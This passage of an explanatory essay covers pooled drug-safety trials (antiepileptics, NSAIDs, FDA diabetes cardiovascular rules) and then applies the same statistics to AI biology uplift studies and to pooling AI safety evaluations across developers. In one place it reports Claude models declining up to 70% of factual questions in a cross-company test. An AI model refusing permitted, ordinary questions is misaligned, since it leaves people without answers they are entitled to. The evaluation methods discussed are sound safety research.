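The class effect was harder to defend for antiepileptic drugs. Hesdorffer and Kanner (2009), in *The FDA alert on suicidality and antiepileptic drugs*, objected that the 11 drugs work in different ways and had very different risk ratios. The FDA's advisers opposed a boxed warning, but the agency used labeling powers it had gained in 2007 to require an ordinary warning on the whole class (FDA, *Suicidal Behavior and Ideation and Antiepileptic Drugs*, 2008). Later trials asked patients about suicidality directly, and Afra reports that a pool of such trials for five newer drugs found no evidence to support the class warning. This weakens the case for warning about every antiepileptic, though it doesn't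 rule out a risk from the original 11.

### Painkillers from four companies, 2013

Academic researchers had to negotiate for the data behind the largest pool of painkiller trials. The Coxib and traditional NSAID Trialists' Collaboration (2013), in *Vascular and upper gastrointestinal effects of non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs*, obtained patient-level data from Merck, Pfizer, Novartis and GSK. Pfizer supplied its celecoxib trials but not those of valdecoxib, a drug of the same type, so the researchers had to use totals for valdecoxib. The pooled data showed that other painkillers carried a similar risk to Merck's rofecoxib. Compared with placebo, rofecoxib raised the rate of heart attacks, strokes and vascular deaths by 38% (7% to 80%), and celecoxib by 36% (0% to 84%). Both drugs were developed to spare COX-1, but diclofenac, an older painkiller that was not, raised the rate by 41%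 (12% to 78%).

The same pool gave the best answer to the naproxen dispute. Few trials had compared naproxen with placebo, so the researchers also compared the two indirectly, using trials that tested COX-2 inhibitors against each. If a COX-2 inhibitor multiplies the risk by 1.4 compared with placebo and by 1.5 compared with naproxen, then naproxen multiplies it by 1.4/1.5, or 0.93, compared with placebo. The combined estimate for naproxen was also 0.93 (0.69 to 1.27). For heart attacks and coronary deaths it was 0.84 (0.52 to 1.35), which is consistent with some protection but not with the 80% reduction needed for naproxen alone to explain the VIGOR result.

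## Diabetes drugs after 2008: pooling planned before the results

Sponsors had designed the pooled trials of rofecoxib, rosiglitazone and antidepressants for other purposes. In December 2008, the FDA asked companies developing drugs for type 2 diabetes to plan the pooling before they ran the trials. It also asked them to show that a new drug did not raise cardiovascular risk by more than a stated amount.

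The rosiglitazone controversy prompted the change, but there had been other warnings. An FDA background paper for its advisers (FDA, 2018) also cites muraglitazar, an experimental diabetes drug. In a 2005 pool of five trials, 35 of 2,374 people on muraglitazar died or had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 9 of 1,351 controls (relative risk 2.23, 95% confidence interval 1.07 to 4.66). In 2008, the ACCORD trial reported 257 deaths among patients aiming for very low blood sugar and 203 among those with ordinary targets. The FDA had been approving diabetes drugs because they lowered blood sugar, but it acknowledged that nobody had convincingly proved that any of them reduced heart disease (American Medical News, 2009).

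### Two limits

In *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008), the FDA asked each sponsor to appoint an independent, blinded committee to adjudicate every cardiovascular death, heart attack and stroke in its phase 2 and phase 3 trials. Phase 2 trials test doses in fairly small groups, and the larger phase 3 trials support approval. The sponsor also had to write a protocol for the meta-analysis, naming the outcomes and statistical methods, and design the trials so that it could combine their results. To get enough events, the FDA wanted sponsors to enroll older and sicker patients and run trials for perhaps two years or more instead of the usual three to six months.

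Before approval, the upper bound of the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio had to be below 1.8. If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, the FDA could still approve the drug but would generally require another trial to show that the upper bound was below 1.3. A sponsor whose pooled trials had too few events to meet the 1.8 limit could run a single large safety trial and use its results alone or add them to the pool.

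The guidance was not legally binding, but a 2007 law had given the FDA power to require trials of drugs already on sale. The European Medicines Agency made a similar demand in 2012, according to *SGLT2 inhibitors in T2D and associated comorbidities*.

### What it takes to rule out a harm

Statisticians call a limit of this kind a non-inferiority margin. The events formula for detecting a harm also gives the number of events needed to exclude one, with the margin in place of the true risk ratio. For a harmless drug (a true ratio of 1) and 90% power, z₂ is 1.28, so excluding 1.8 takes

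D = 4(1.96 + 1.28)² / (ln 1.8)² ≈ 122 events

SUSTAIN-6, a trial of semaglutide before its approval, was designed to run until it had at least 122 events and the last patient to join had been in it for two years. Excluding a risk ratio of 1.3 takes about 610 events, five times as many. In 2008, most of the FDA's advisers had favoured a limit between 1.2 and 1.4, and excluding 1.2 would have taken about 1,260 events.

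Ruling out a harm is different from failing to find one. Suppose a company's trials record 40 events, 20 in each group. The risk ratio is 1, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.54 to 1.86. An ordinary test shows no significant increase, so the company could truthfully report no evidence of harm. The drug still fails under the 2008 rule, because the data are compatible with an 86% increase in risk. A sponsor that collects little data will probably pass an ordinary test, but is unlikely to get its drug approved if it has to rule out a set increase in risk.

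Passing does not prove that a drug is harmless, however. These are the approximate chances of passing each limit, for events split about evenly between the groups:

| True risk ratio | Passes 1.8 limit with 122 events | Passes 1.3 limit with 610 events |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 97% | over 99% |
| 1.0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1.1 | 78% | 54% |
| 1.2 | 61% | 17% |
| 1.3 | 44% | 2.5% |
| 1.8 | 2.5% | under 0.1% |

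A drug that raised the risk by 30% would pass the first limit nearly half the time, so the second limit mattered. The FDA also warned sponsors against relying on the upper bound of the confidence interval alone. An estimate of 1.5 would not be reassuring even with an upper bound below 1.8, because the interval would start at about 1.25 and the drug would almost certainly be harmful.

Whether rosiglitazone met the thresholds depended on the outcome measured. GSK's own pool had an upper confidence limit of 1.70 for myocardial ischaemia, below the first threshold, although the increase was statistically significant. In RECORD, the upper confidence limit was 1.16 for the main outcome, below the 1.3 threshold, but 1.63 for heart attacks alone.

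### From pooled trials to large ones

Planning a pool in advance makes it harder for analysts to choose trials or outcomes that suit them, but the pool can still contain too few heart attacks to reveal a harm. Pink Sheet's *FDA Diabetes Guidance Encourages Enrollment Of Sicker Patients* recounts that the FDA's advisers, when reviewing the diabetes drug dapagliflozin, questioned the usefulness of meta-analyses based mainly on short trials in patients unlikely to have cardiovascular events. For insulin degludec, a meta-analysis showed a possible cardiovascular risk. Most of the advisers thought Novo Nordisk could investigate it in a dedicated trial after approval, according to Pink Sheet's *Insulin Degludec's CV Risks Can Be Studied Post-Approval, Cmte. Says*.

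Sponsors therefore came to rely on large cardiovascular outcome trials. Cefalu, Kaul and colleagues (2018), in *Cardiovascular Outcomes Trials in Type 2 Diabetes*, counted nine that had reported results, 13 under way and four that sponsors had terminated. All nine met their non-inferiority margins.

The outcome trials gave the FDA far more data than it was used to. In 2008, its reviewers had 40 cardiovascular events to examine for saxagliptin, 38 for liraglutide and 18 for alogliptin. The outcome trials recorded 1,222 for saxagliptin, 1,302 for liraglutide and 621 for alogliptin.

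### Heart failure, amputations and unexpected benefits

The saxagliptin trial, SAVOR-TIMI 53, enrolled 16,492 people and followed them for a median of 2.1 years. The hazard ratio for its main outcome, a combination of cardiovascular death, heart attack and stroke, was 1.00 (0.89 to 1.12). But 3.5% of patients on saxagliptin were hospitalized for heart failure, compared with 2.8% on placebo, a hazard ratio of 1.27 (1.07 to 1.51). Saxagliptin had easily passed the FDA's test, which did not require sponsors to count heart failure.

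The other evidence on heart failure is mixed. The FDA's reviewers saw a similar increase with alogliptin, a drug of the same class, but it was not statistically significant. Xu and Rajaratnam report no increase with a third drug, sitagliptin, in a trial of 14,671 people (hazard ratio 1.00, 0.83 to 1.20), and none in the health records of nearly 1.5 million patients. Even so, SAVOR's result deserves more weight than the health records because SAVOR was a randomised trial and its planners had chosen heart failure as a secondary outcome in advance. In 2016 the FDA added heart failure warnings to the labels of saxagliptin and alogliptin.

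Some of the trials showed benefits that their sponsors had not been required to look for. A trial designed to exclude harm can also show benefit because researchers can use the same confidence interval to assess both. An upper limit below 1.3 excludes a 30% increase in risk, and one below 1 shows that the drug reduced the risk.

The best-known benefits came from SGLT2 inhibitors, which lower blood sugar by making the kidneys pass more sugar into the urine. Empagliflozin was the first to show a benefit, in the EMPA-REG OUTCOME trial, mostly through fewer cardiovascular deaths. Non-fatal heart attacks fell little, and there was a hint of more strokes. The *Report from the 4th Cardiovascular Outcome Trial (CVOT) Summit* notes that canagliflozin, another SGLT2 inhibitor, reduced cardiovascular events in the CANVAS trials and also benefited the kidneys. But people taking canagliflozin in CANVAS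 also had more amputations, an increase that EMPA-REG OUTCOME had not found with empagliflozin.

Liraglutide, which works differently, also reduced cardiovascular events. The FDA later approved both empagliflozin and liraglutide for reducing cardiovascular deaths in people with type 2 diabetes, according to RAPS's *FDA revamps safety testing for new type 2 diabetes*.

### Was the rule excessive?

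Companies and some patient advocates objected to the cost and delay from the start. Pink Sheet (2008) quoted an estimate that a sponsor might need 4,000 to 6,000 patients at about $30,000 each, or $120 million to $180 million in total. At that price, SAVOR's 16,492 patients would have cost nearly $500 million. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Diabetes drug delays stir controversy* reported a warning from the publisher Kelly Close that the rule would add years to the development of more than 100 diabetes drugs.

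Ten years later, critics could add that none of the completed trials had found an increase in heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths. The FDA had demanded the same evidence for every drug, whether or not the early trials gave reason for concern. Many outcome trials had mainly enrolled people at high cardiovascular risk, so their results might not apply to healthier patients.

The rule's supporters included Steven Nissen, who had led the 2007 rosiglitazone analysis and recommended the two-step process. He told AJMC's *After FDA Panel Vote, Some See Next Generation of Cardiovascular Safety Trials* (2018) that outcome trials were bound to reveal unexpected effects. He cited heart failure with saxagliptin, amputations with canagliflozin, and evidence that liraglutide and similar drugs did not cause pancreatitis. He also doubted that looser standards would make drugs cheaper. Cefalu's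 group accepted that the trials had added to drug costs but rejected the claim that they had discouraged companies from developing new drugs.

Finding no harmful drug among the first few tested is weaker evidence against the rule than it seems. If eight unrelated drugs all prove safe, the true share of harmful drugs could still be as high as 31% (at that share, the chance that all eight are safe is 5%). The eight drugs in the FDA's 2018 review came from only three classes, so they provide less information than eight unrelated drugs would. Companies may also have abandoned risky drugs because they knew the test was coming.

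But the most valuable findings concerned heart failure, amputations and benefits, which the 1.3 limit was not meant to detect. These findings are a good reason to run large, long randomised trials, but a weaker reason to require sponsors to rule out the same 30% increase in risk for every new drug in a familiar class.

### The change of approach in 2020

In October 2018, the FDA's advisers voted 10 to 9 to keep requiring every new diabetes drug to exclude an unacceptable cardiovascular risk. FDA's *Summary Minutes of the Endocrinologic and Metabolic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2019) records that, despite the close vote, all of them wanted changes, including more attention to heart failure and kidney disease, and most wanted to replace the two limits. Many favoured a single limit before approval, such as 1.5, which would take about 256 events to exclude. Some thought adjudication committees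 were necessary for removing false reports, while others thought the committees might change how investigators behaved.

FDA's draft guidance *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020) withdrew the 2008 rule and set no new margin. The agency explained that no outcome trial had found an increased risk of events such as heart attacks, and that some had found a reduced risk. Its advisers had also urged it to base any requirement for later trials on warning signs in a drug's own data.

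Under the draft, sponsors need at least 4,000 patient-years on the new drug in phase 3 trials, with 1,500 patients taking it for at least a year and 500 for at least two. At least 1,200 patients must be over 65 or have cardiovascular disease or moderate to severe kidney disease. Sponsors must still adjudicate cardiovascular events. Companies called the total unnecessarily large, according to Pink Sheet's *Diabetes Drugs*.

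If patients in a programme of that size had 1.5 events per 100 patient-years and the control group was equally large, there would be about 120 events, almost enough to exclude a risk ratio of 1.8. The draft therefore keeps something close to the old first stage, at least for sponsors with large control groups. But it drops the routine second stage, whose trials were the most likely to detect a problem like saxagliptin's.

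### Rules for pooling any drug's trials

A month after the advisers' vote, the FDA published *Meta-Analyses of Randomized Controlled Clinical Trials to Evaluate the Safety* (2018), which gives general advice for all drugs. It recommends that analysts write a protocol before selecting trials and make it public, for example in an online registry. The protocol should define the harm, the period in which events count and any adjudication procedure, and apply them in the same way to all the trials.

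The plan should also set the rules for choosing trials, and people who do not know the results should apply those rules where possible. The FDA prefers a few good trials to a larger set that includes poor ones. If one trial first raised the suspicion of harm, analysts who include it should also show the pooled result without it. The rofecoxib result, for example, was not significant without VIGOR.

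The protocol must specify the main statistical method, the alternative analyses and the subgroups. The FDA does not prescribe a method, but it advises against continuity corrections, such as adding 0.5 to the counts, which shrank the rosiglitazone estimates.

Analysts can correct for testing many outcomes and subgroups only if they listed the tests beforehand, because otherwise nobody knows how many they ran. When a meta-analysis is the only evidence, the FDA suggests a stricter significance threshold, such as 0.01 or 0.001. The 2007 rosiglitazone result (p = 0.03) would meet neither threshold. The doubling of suicidality in children on antidepressants (p of about 0.002) would meet the 0.01 threshold but not the 0.001 one.

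The agency declined to set a single threshold because a serious enough harm may call for action on weaker evidence. It had acted on such evidence when it extended its antidepressant warning to young adults, whose odds ratio of 1.55 (0.91 to 2.70) was not significant but fitted the pattern of risk falling with age.

FDA's website still labels the document a draft and "not for implementation", but the agency has continued to pool trials. In January 2026 it asked manufacturers to remove warnings about suicidal thoughts from three weight-loss drugs, including semaglutide, after pooling 91 placebo-controlled trials of 107,910 patients (Becker's Hospital Review, *FDA moves to strike suicide risk warnings from 3 GLP-1s*, 2026). The pooled data showed no increased risk, though many trials of these drugs had excluded the people for whom the warning mattered most.

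## AI help in biology: pooling small trials of human uplift

Some tests of AI systems, called uplift studies, are designed like drug trials. Researchers assign people to work with or without an AI system, ideally at random, and compare the two groups' results. Many of these studies concern biology, because AI companies and governments worry that AI could give untrained people skills that only experts used to have. To them, a higher success rate in the AI group is a warning sign, much as extra heart attacks were in the rofecoxib trials.

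Most uplift studies are small, and their results range from no measurable help to a fourfold improvement.

### The largest laboratory trial

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to attempt five tasks. Together the tasks modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence, using low-risk materials. The AI group (77 people) could use the internet and the latest large language models (LLMs) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The control group (76 people) could use the internet with AI tools blocked. Participants knew which group they were in, but the staff who assessed their work did not.

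The preregistered main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group and five in the control group did so.

| Task | AI group | Control group | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 0.759 |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | 0.752 |
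| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 0.192 |
| Micropipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) | 0.329 |
| RNA quantification (extension) | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 0.290 |

The p-values come from one-sided tests, which check only whether the AI group did better. A two-sided test, like those in the drug trials, would roughly double the cell culture p-value of 0.059.

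The AI group did better on four of the five tasks but slightly worse on the main outcome. Only nine participants in both groups combined achieved the main outcome, so that difference could easily be due to chance. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, notes that one or two lucky participants could swing the result. Two more completions in the AI group would have moved the ratio from 0.79 to 1.18. A trial needs about 65 events, such as heart attacks or completed tasks, to detect a doubling reliably.

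Hong's team had expected far more completions, 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. Outside forecasters also overestimated completions. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 of them before the results were known, and the median forecasts were 27% with AI and 12% without (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*). The virologists were furthest off, at 40% and 30%.

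Other measures tended to favour the AI group. Its members completed the cell culture task about six days sooner on average (p = 0.02), and for 21 of the 22 steps that the team tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. These 21 results are not independent, because anyone who reached a late step had already passed the earlier ones.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, funded the trial along with Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board, which commented on the design and authorized publication. According to Hong and colleagues, the funders had no authority over how the team designed or ran the trial. The team registered its statistical plan before learning who was in which group, and published its code.

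### Partial pooling across tasks

Hong's team pooled the trial's five tasks to get more out of the data. The two simple ways to analyse the tasks both have drawbacks. Analysing each task separately leaves five very uncertain estimates. Assuming that AI helps equally with every task gives one precise estimate, but the assumption may be false.

Partial pooling is a compromise. It estimates an average effect and how much the effect varies between tasks, then pulls each task's estimate towards the average. The less certain a task's own estimate is, the further it moves. In the simplest version, on a log scale,

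adjusted estimate = w × task's own estimate + (1 − w) × average

where w = τ² / (τ² + SE²). Here τ is the standard deviation of the true effects across tasks, and SE is the standard error of the task's own estimate. If the effects hardly vary, τ is close to zero and every task gets the average. If they vary a great deal, w is close to 1 and each task keeps its own estimate.

In molecular cloning, 12 of 77 people succeeded with AI and 14 of 76 without, an odds ratio of 0.82. If τ is 0.3, the average odds ratio across the five tasks is about 1.39 and w for cloning is 0.33, so pooling moves the cloning estimate from 0.82 to 1.17. The cell culture estimate is more precise and moves less, from 1.79 to 1.55. AI now appears to help with cloning, entirely because of results on other tasks. This shift is reasonable if the tasks call on similar kinds of help, but misleading if the AI models were unusually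 bad at cloning, and the participants' transcripts suggest that they often were.

Hong and colleagues used a model that also allowed for differences in skill between participants. The same 153 people attempted all the tasks, so treating the results as if they came from 765 different people would make the estimate look more certain than it is.

The model estimated that people with AI were 1.42 times as likely as people without it to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. This means that, given the model and its priors, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies in that range. The probability that AI helped at all was 85.5%, which includes improvements too small to matter.

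The interval makes an increase of more than about 2.6 times unlikely. It does not exclude a doubling, no effect, or a reduction in success of about a quarter. It applies only to novices using mid-2025 AI models for eight weeks. For the core tasks, the same statistical model gave a ratio of 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35), even though the observed ratio for completing all three tasks was 0.79.

Hong's team decided on this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the registered comparison. But the team had less freedom than Jüni's group had with rofecoxib, because they pooled every task in the trial and defined success on each before knowing who had used AI. Three alternative models gave broadly similar pooled estimates.

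### A fourfold effect on computer-based tasks

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect. Their 57 novices answered biology questions or solved problems on a computer, with no laboratory work. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four question sets with expert scores available, novices with AI scored higher than the experts.

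The study combined two designs. Ten people without a science background worked on many written questions over two months, sometimes with AI and sometimes without, in alternation. The other 47 had science backgrounds and could program, and each typically did one long task, either with or without AI. The available models changed partway through, and a few participants found some of the questions online.

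The AI models alone often scored higher than the novices who used them. This may explain why Zhang's result differs so much from Hong's, because a participant can submit the model's answer to a written question but has to carry out its advice in a laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that covers both studies, describes the evidence on laboratory tasks as mixed.

### Ten people at Los Alamos

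*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. None had worked in a biology laboratory. Five used the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and five used only the internet. Three of the five people with AI finished a three-day task on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it.

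That is a risk ratio of 3, with an interval from about 0.45 to 20. After a second attempt, four people in the AI group had finished. The control group's total is unclear, because the article describes one more success, which would make two, but gives the total as three. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap between the groups.

Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that uplift studies should not aim for statistical significance, because people differ too much and the outcomes are too hard to measure. They recommend recording in detail how people use AI at each stage. Such records can show how AI helps or misleads people, but a regulator would still need quantitative data to tell whether the risk has doubled.

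### Developers' own trials

When AI developers release a major new model, they usually publish a system card describing its abilities and risks. In its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported a trial in which biologists with PhD-level training wrote a plan for a difficult virology task. They did no laboratory work. Graders counted critical failures, any one of which would have ruined the plan, out of a possible 18.

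Twelve people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, and ten using an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6. The Mythos Preview group's plans were significantly better than those of six people who had only the internet. Nobody produced a complete plan. An earlier trial compared ten people using a still older model, Opus 4.5, with 11 controls, and the AI group averaged 5.6 failures.

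These averages are not enough to conclude that Opus 4.6 was less helpful than the model it replaced. The Opus 4.5 participants had four days to use their 16 working hours, while the others had three. The groups were also made up of different people, with only ten in each. Comparing the AI groups directly also ignores each trial's own controls, the same mistake that made rosiglitazone look harmless in the crude totals.

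Other developer trials are harder to use. The same card describes ten biologists who used Mythos Preview to write plans for a catastrophic scenario, but reports no control group. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 cites uplift trials in its conclusions on biological risk as evidence that the model rarely produced novel approaches, but gives no group sizes or success rates there. A meta-analysis cannot include a result without those numbers, and leaving it out may bias the pooled estimate, as leaving out unpublished trials did for rofecoxib.

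### What happens if we pool them anyway

The two laboratory studies are the easiest to combine because both measured how many novices finished. Inverse-variance weighting of Hong's main outcome and the first attempts at Los Alamos gives a ratio of 1.20, with an interval of 0.42 to 3.45. The Los Alamos pilot had 6% of the participants but gets 31% of the weight, because it had four successes compared with Hong's nine. The pooled figure averages results from a three-day task with staff on hand and a much harder series of tasks that people did alone over eight weeks.

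Combining Hong's main outcome with Zhang's result is worse. I² is 82%, and the pooled ratio of 3.4 (2.2 to 5.3) is an average that applies to neither laboratory work nor written questions, although it looks like solid evidence of a large effect.

The Anthropic trial does not fit directly into either pool because it measured the average number of failures. Statisticians can put such results on a common scale by dividing the difference between groups by the standard deviation, but writing a better plan would still not be equivalent to completing an experiment. Even ratios of success rates are hard to compare between tasks. In Hong's trial, 55% of the control group succeeded at cell culture, so the ratio could not have exceeded about 1.8 even if everyone with AI had succeeded. A fourfold improvement is possible only when at most a quarter of the controls succeed.

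The participants also differed. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that uplift may depend on how much people already know. A novice may not notice when a model is wrong, while an expert may need less help. An average over novices and PhD-level biologists would hide this difference. A government worried about one of those groups needs an estimate for that group.

Differences in control conditions also make pooling harder. Hong's team blocked AI tools on the network and on participants' devices, but four of the 76 controls still reported occasionally using AI to study. Zhang's team had to tell participants how to avoid the AI summaries in Google's search results. As AI spreads through ordinary websites, fewer people will use the internet without it, so "internet only" will be a less realistic comparison and may mean something different in a trial run two years later.

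### Models replaced within months

Merck sold the same drug from 1999 to 2004, so its early trials were still informative about what patients were taking in 2004. AI models change much faster. In an essay published by the research organisation METR, a researcher who helped run Hong's trial counted four new frontier models launched during the trial. Two of them became available to participants before the trial ended.

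Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) showed in November, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, that such a result can soon need revising. They re-examined the transcripts and laboratory notebooks from Hong's trial to find out why so few people in the AI group succeeded at cloning. The original analysis had recorded 56 people as requesting the right materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, so lack of manual skill seemed to be the main obstacle. But the notebooks showed that only 29 had used a combination of materials and method that could have worked. Of those 29, 41% succeeded, about twice the 21% implied by the original count.

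Like the Columbia University review of suicidal events, this recount needed individual records. It does not change how many people succeeded, and the 29 may also have been the more capable participants. But it suggests that some of the failures came from bad advice rather than poor lab technique. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the important mistakes, and they expect that trials with newer models could find more uplift.

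### One protocol, repeated

Most of these obstacles would shrink if researchers kept the tasks, the recruitment rules and the control condition the same and changed only the models. Each new trial could then update a pooled estimate, as in a cumulative meta-analysis. Pooling the control groups would also give a much more precise estimate of how often novices succeed without AI, which Hong's trial put at 6.6% based on five successes.

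The analysis would still need to estimate how the effect changes from one generation of models to the next, because an ordinary pooled average would mix the newest model with ones that nobody uses any more. It would use partial pooling across models, as Hong's team did across tasks. The older trials would help establish the trend, and the newest would show whether it had continued. Each trial would still need its own control group, in case the participants or the internet had changed.

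The METR essay proposes a trial about every six months, or a continuous one that recruits new participants as developers release new models. Hong's trial cost $1.9 million, and most of that was a fixed cost, so adding another model would be fairly cheap. The essay suggests that AI companies could pool money for the trials, and argues that skilled staff are scarcer than funds.

Repeating the trial would not make small effects easy to find. After learning Hong's result, Parry's forecasters expected 7% of the AI group to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. If the control rate stayed at 6.6%, detecting an increase to 11% would take about 120 completions, or nine trials of the same size. A single trial of that size would detect a rise of 15 percentage points, the METR essay's example of a larger uplift, about three times in four.

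Developers could also decide in advance how much uplift a trial must rule out, as the FDA did with risk for diabetes drugs. Ruling out a doubling of the success rate with 90% power requires about 87 successful completions. If 6% of participants succeed, the trial would need about 1,450 people, so researchers would probably need easier tasks or a measure of partial progress.

In September 2026, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's judgement about chemical and biological risks, urged the company to expand its evaluations with human participants. Active Site has said it intends to repeat its trial, but in November Rodriguez and colleagues still described laboratory trials of more advanced models as future work.

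## Pooling AI evaluation results across developers

A drug meta-analysis pools comparisons between treated groups and their controls, but most evaluations of AI models, apart from uplift trials, have no control group. A developer gives one model a set of prompts or tasks, counts how often it does something dangerous or dishonest, and reports that rate.

Averaging these rates across developers would be like adding up the heart attacks in every rosiglitazone group and ignoring the controls. The result would depend heavily on how hard each developer's tests were and how many each developer ran.

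### Restoring a comparison

Suppose two developers each test a filter that blocks harmful answers. Developer A uses difficult prompts. Its model gives harmful answers to 40% of them with the filter off and 4% with it on. Developer B uses easier prompts, and its rates are 4% and 0.4%. If both publish only the rate with the filter on, A's model looks ten times as dangerous as B's. Comparing each model's rates with the filter off and on shows that both filters block 90% of harmful answers, and an analyst could reasonably pool that figure.

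Testers can build a comparison into an evaluation in several ways:

| Comparison | What pooling could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One model with and without a safeguard | How well that type of safeguard works | Safeguards of the same type may differ between companies |
| A new model and the one it replaces | Whether a behaviour is becoming more common | One company's improvement can cancel out another's decline |
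| The same test on several developers' models | Which models do worse than the others | The test may suit some models better than others |

In each case the tester can give both sides the same prompts. Drug investigators can rarely do the equivalent with patients, so they need randomisation.

An old model with freely downloadable weights could serve as a common control, much as a placebo does. If every developer ran its own test on that model too, analysts could see how hard each test was. The control would need replacing once it passed or failed nearly every test.

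Comparing how often two models show a rare behaviour takes many runs, where a run is one attempt by a model at one prompt or task. Suppose the old model fails once in 2,000 runs and the new one once in 1,000. Detecting that doubling takes about 65 failures across both models, which requires about 43,000 runs of each. If four developers pooled their comparisons, each would need about 11,000 runs of its old model and 11,000 of its new one. They would then know whether the new models were generally worse than the ones they replaced, but they might not know which developers' models were worse.

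### What four developers can see together

The chance of seeing a behaviour at least once in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is its probability on each run. If a model shows the behaviour once in 2,000 runs on average, a developer that does 1,000 runs has a 39% chance of seeing it. If four developers each do 1,000 runs, and their models all show the behaviour at that rate, they have an 86% chance of seeing it at least once in the combined 4,000 runs.

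The gain disappears if only one of the models has the problem:

| | All four models fail once in 2,000 runs | One model fails once in 500 runs, the others never |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures in 4,000 pooled runs | 2 | 2 |
| Pooled rate | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Chance that the pool contains a failure | 86% | 86% |
| Chance that a developer sees one in its own 1,000 runs | 39% | 86% for the faulty model, 0% for the others |

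Both columns have the same pooled rate, although the faulty model on the right fails four times as often as any model on the left. That model's developer would have had an 86% chance of finding the problem without pooling.

Listing the failures by model helps, but two failures are too few to show whether one model is more prone to fail than the others. If all four models were equally prone to fail, both failures would still come from the same model a quarter of the time. The chance that four failures would all come from the same model is only 1 in 64, so that result would be reasonable evidence that the model was different. A model that fails once in 500 runs needs about 2,000 runs to produce four failures.

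Developers can add runs more easily than drug sponsors can add patients, so a developer that wants 4,000 runs may not need a pool to get them. Large evaluations still cost money, especially when people grade the answers. Pooling helps more by combining results from the different prompts and models that developers test. Once one developer finds a prompt that triggers a failure, the others can run it thousands of times on their own models.

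### No failures in n runs

A test with no failures does not show that the failure rate is zero. The usual upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of happening. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

A test of 1,000 runs with no failures is therefore compatible with a failure rate as high as 1 in 333. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 2,000 takes about 6,000 runs without a failure. The same formula gives the limit of about 1 in 1,500 for suicides in the antidepressant trials.

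If four developers each have 1,000 runs without a failure, the pooled bound on the failure rate is 3/4,000, or 1 in 1,333. But this is a bound on the average rate across the four models. One of them could still fail once in 333 runs if the other three never fail, so pooling does not lower the bound for the worst model.

The formula also assumes that the runs are independent, and repeated runs of one prompt are not. A model that answers a question safely once will probably answer it safely the next time. Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective number of runs:

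effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of runs per prompt, and ρ measures how alike those runs are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Suppose a developer runs 50 prompts 20 times each. If ρ is 0.2, the 1,000 runs provide as much information as about 208 independent runs, and the upper bound rises from 1 in 333 to roughly 1 in 70. If ρ is 1, the developer has in effect run each of the 50 prompts once, and the bound is about 1 in 17.

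Several versions built on the same base model may share a weakness, so ten clean results from one family are much weaker evidence than ten from unrelated models. Even four unrelated models are a small sample. If none of them has a particular flaw, as many as 53% of similar models could still have it, because at that rate four models would all lack the flaw about 5% of the time.

### Testing each other's models

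In a 2025 pilot, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly released models, with some of the surrounding safeguards relaxed, and both published their results. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, cites the pilot as an example of cross-company testing, which he expects to catch problems that a single developer would miss.

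The pilot let each company compare the other's models with its own on the same test, which separate reports don't allow. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, Anthropic's Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined less often but made more errors. Which company did better depends on whether a refusal counts as a failure, a success or neither, and developers would have to agree on that before pooling their results.

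Tests by two companies on a few models do not amount to a pool, but developers have other channels. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry group that helped fund the largest uplift trial, announced an agreement to share safety information. Felstead notes that the Forum has published very little about how the sharing works. In September 2026, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

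### What published results leave out

Outsiders could try to pool published results, as Nissen and Wolski did with GSK's trial summaries. Developers publish many evaluations, but usually without the details needed to combine them.

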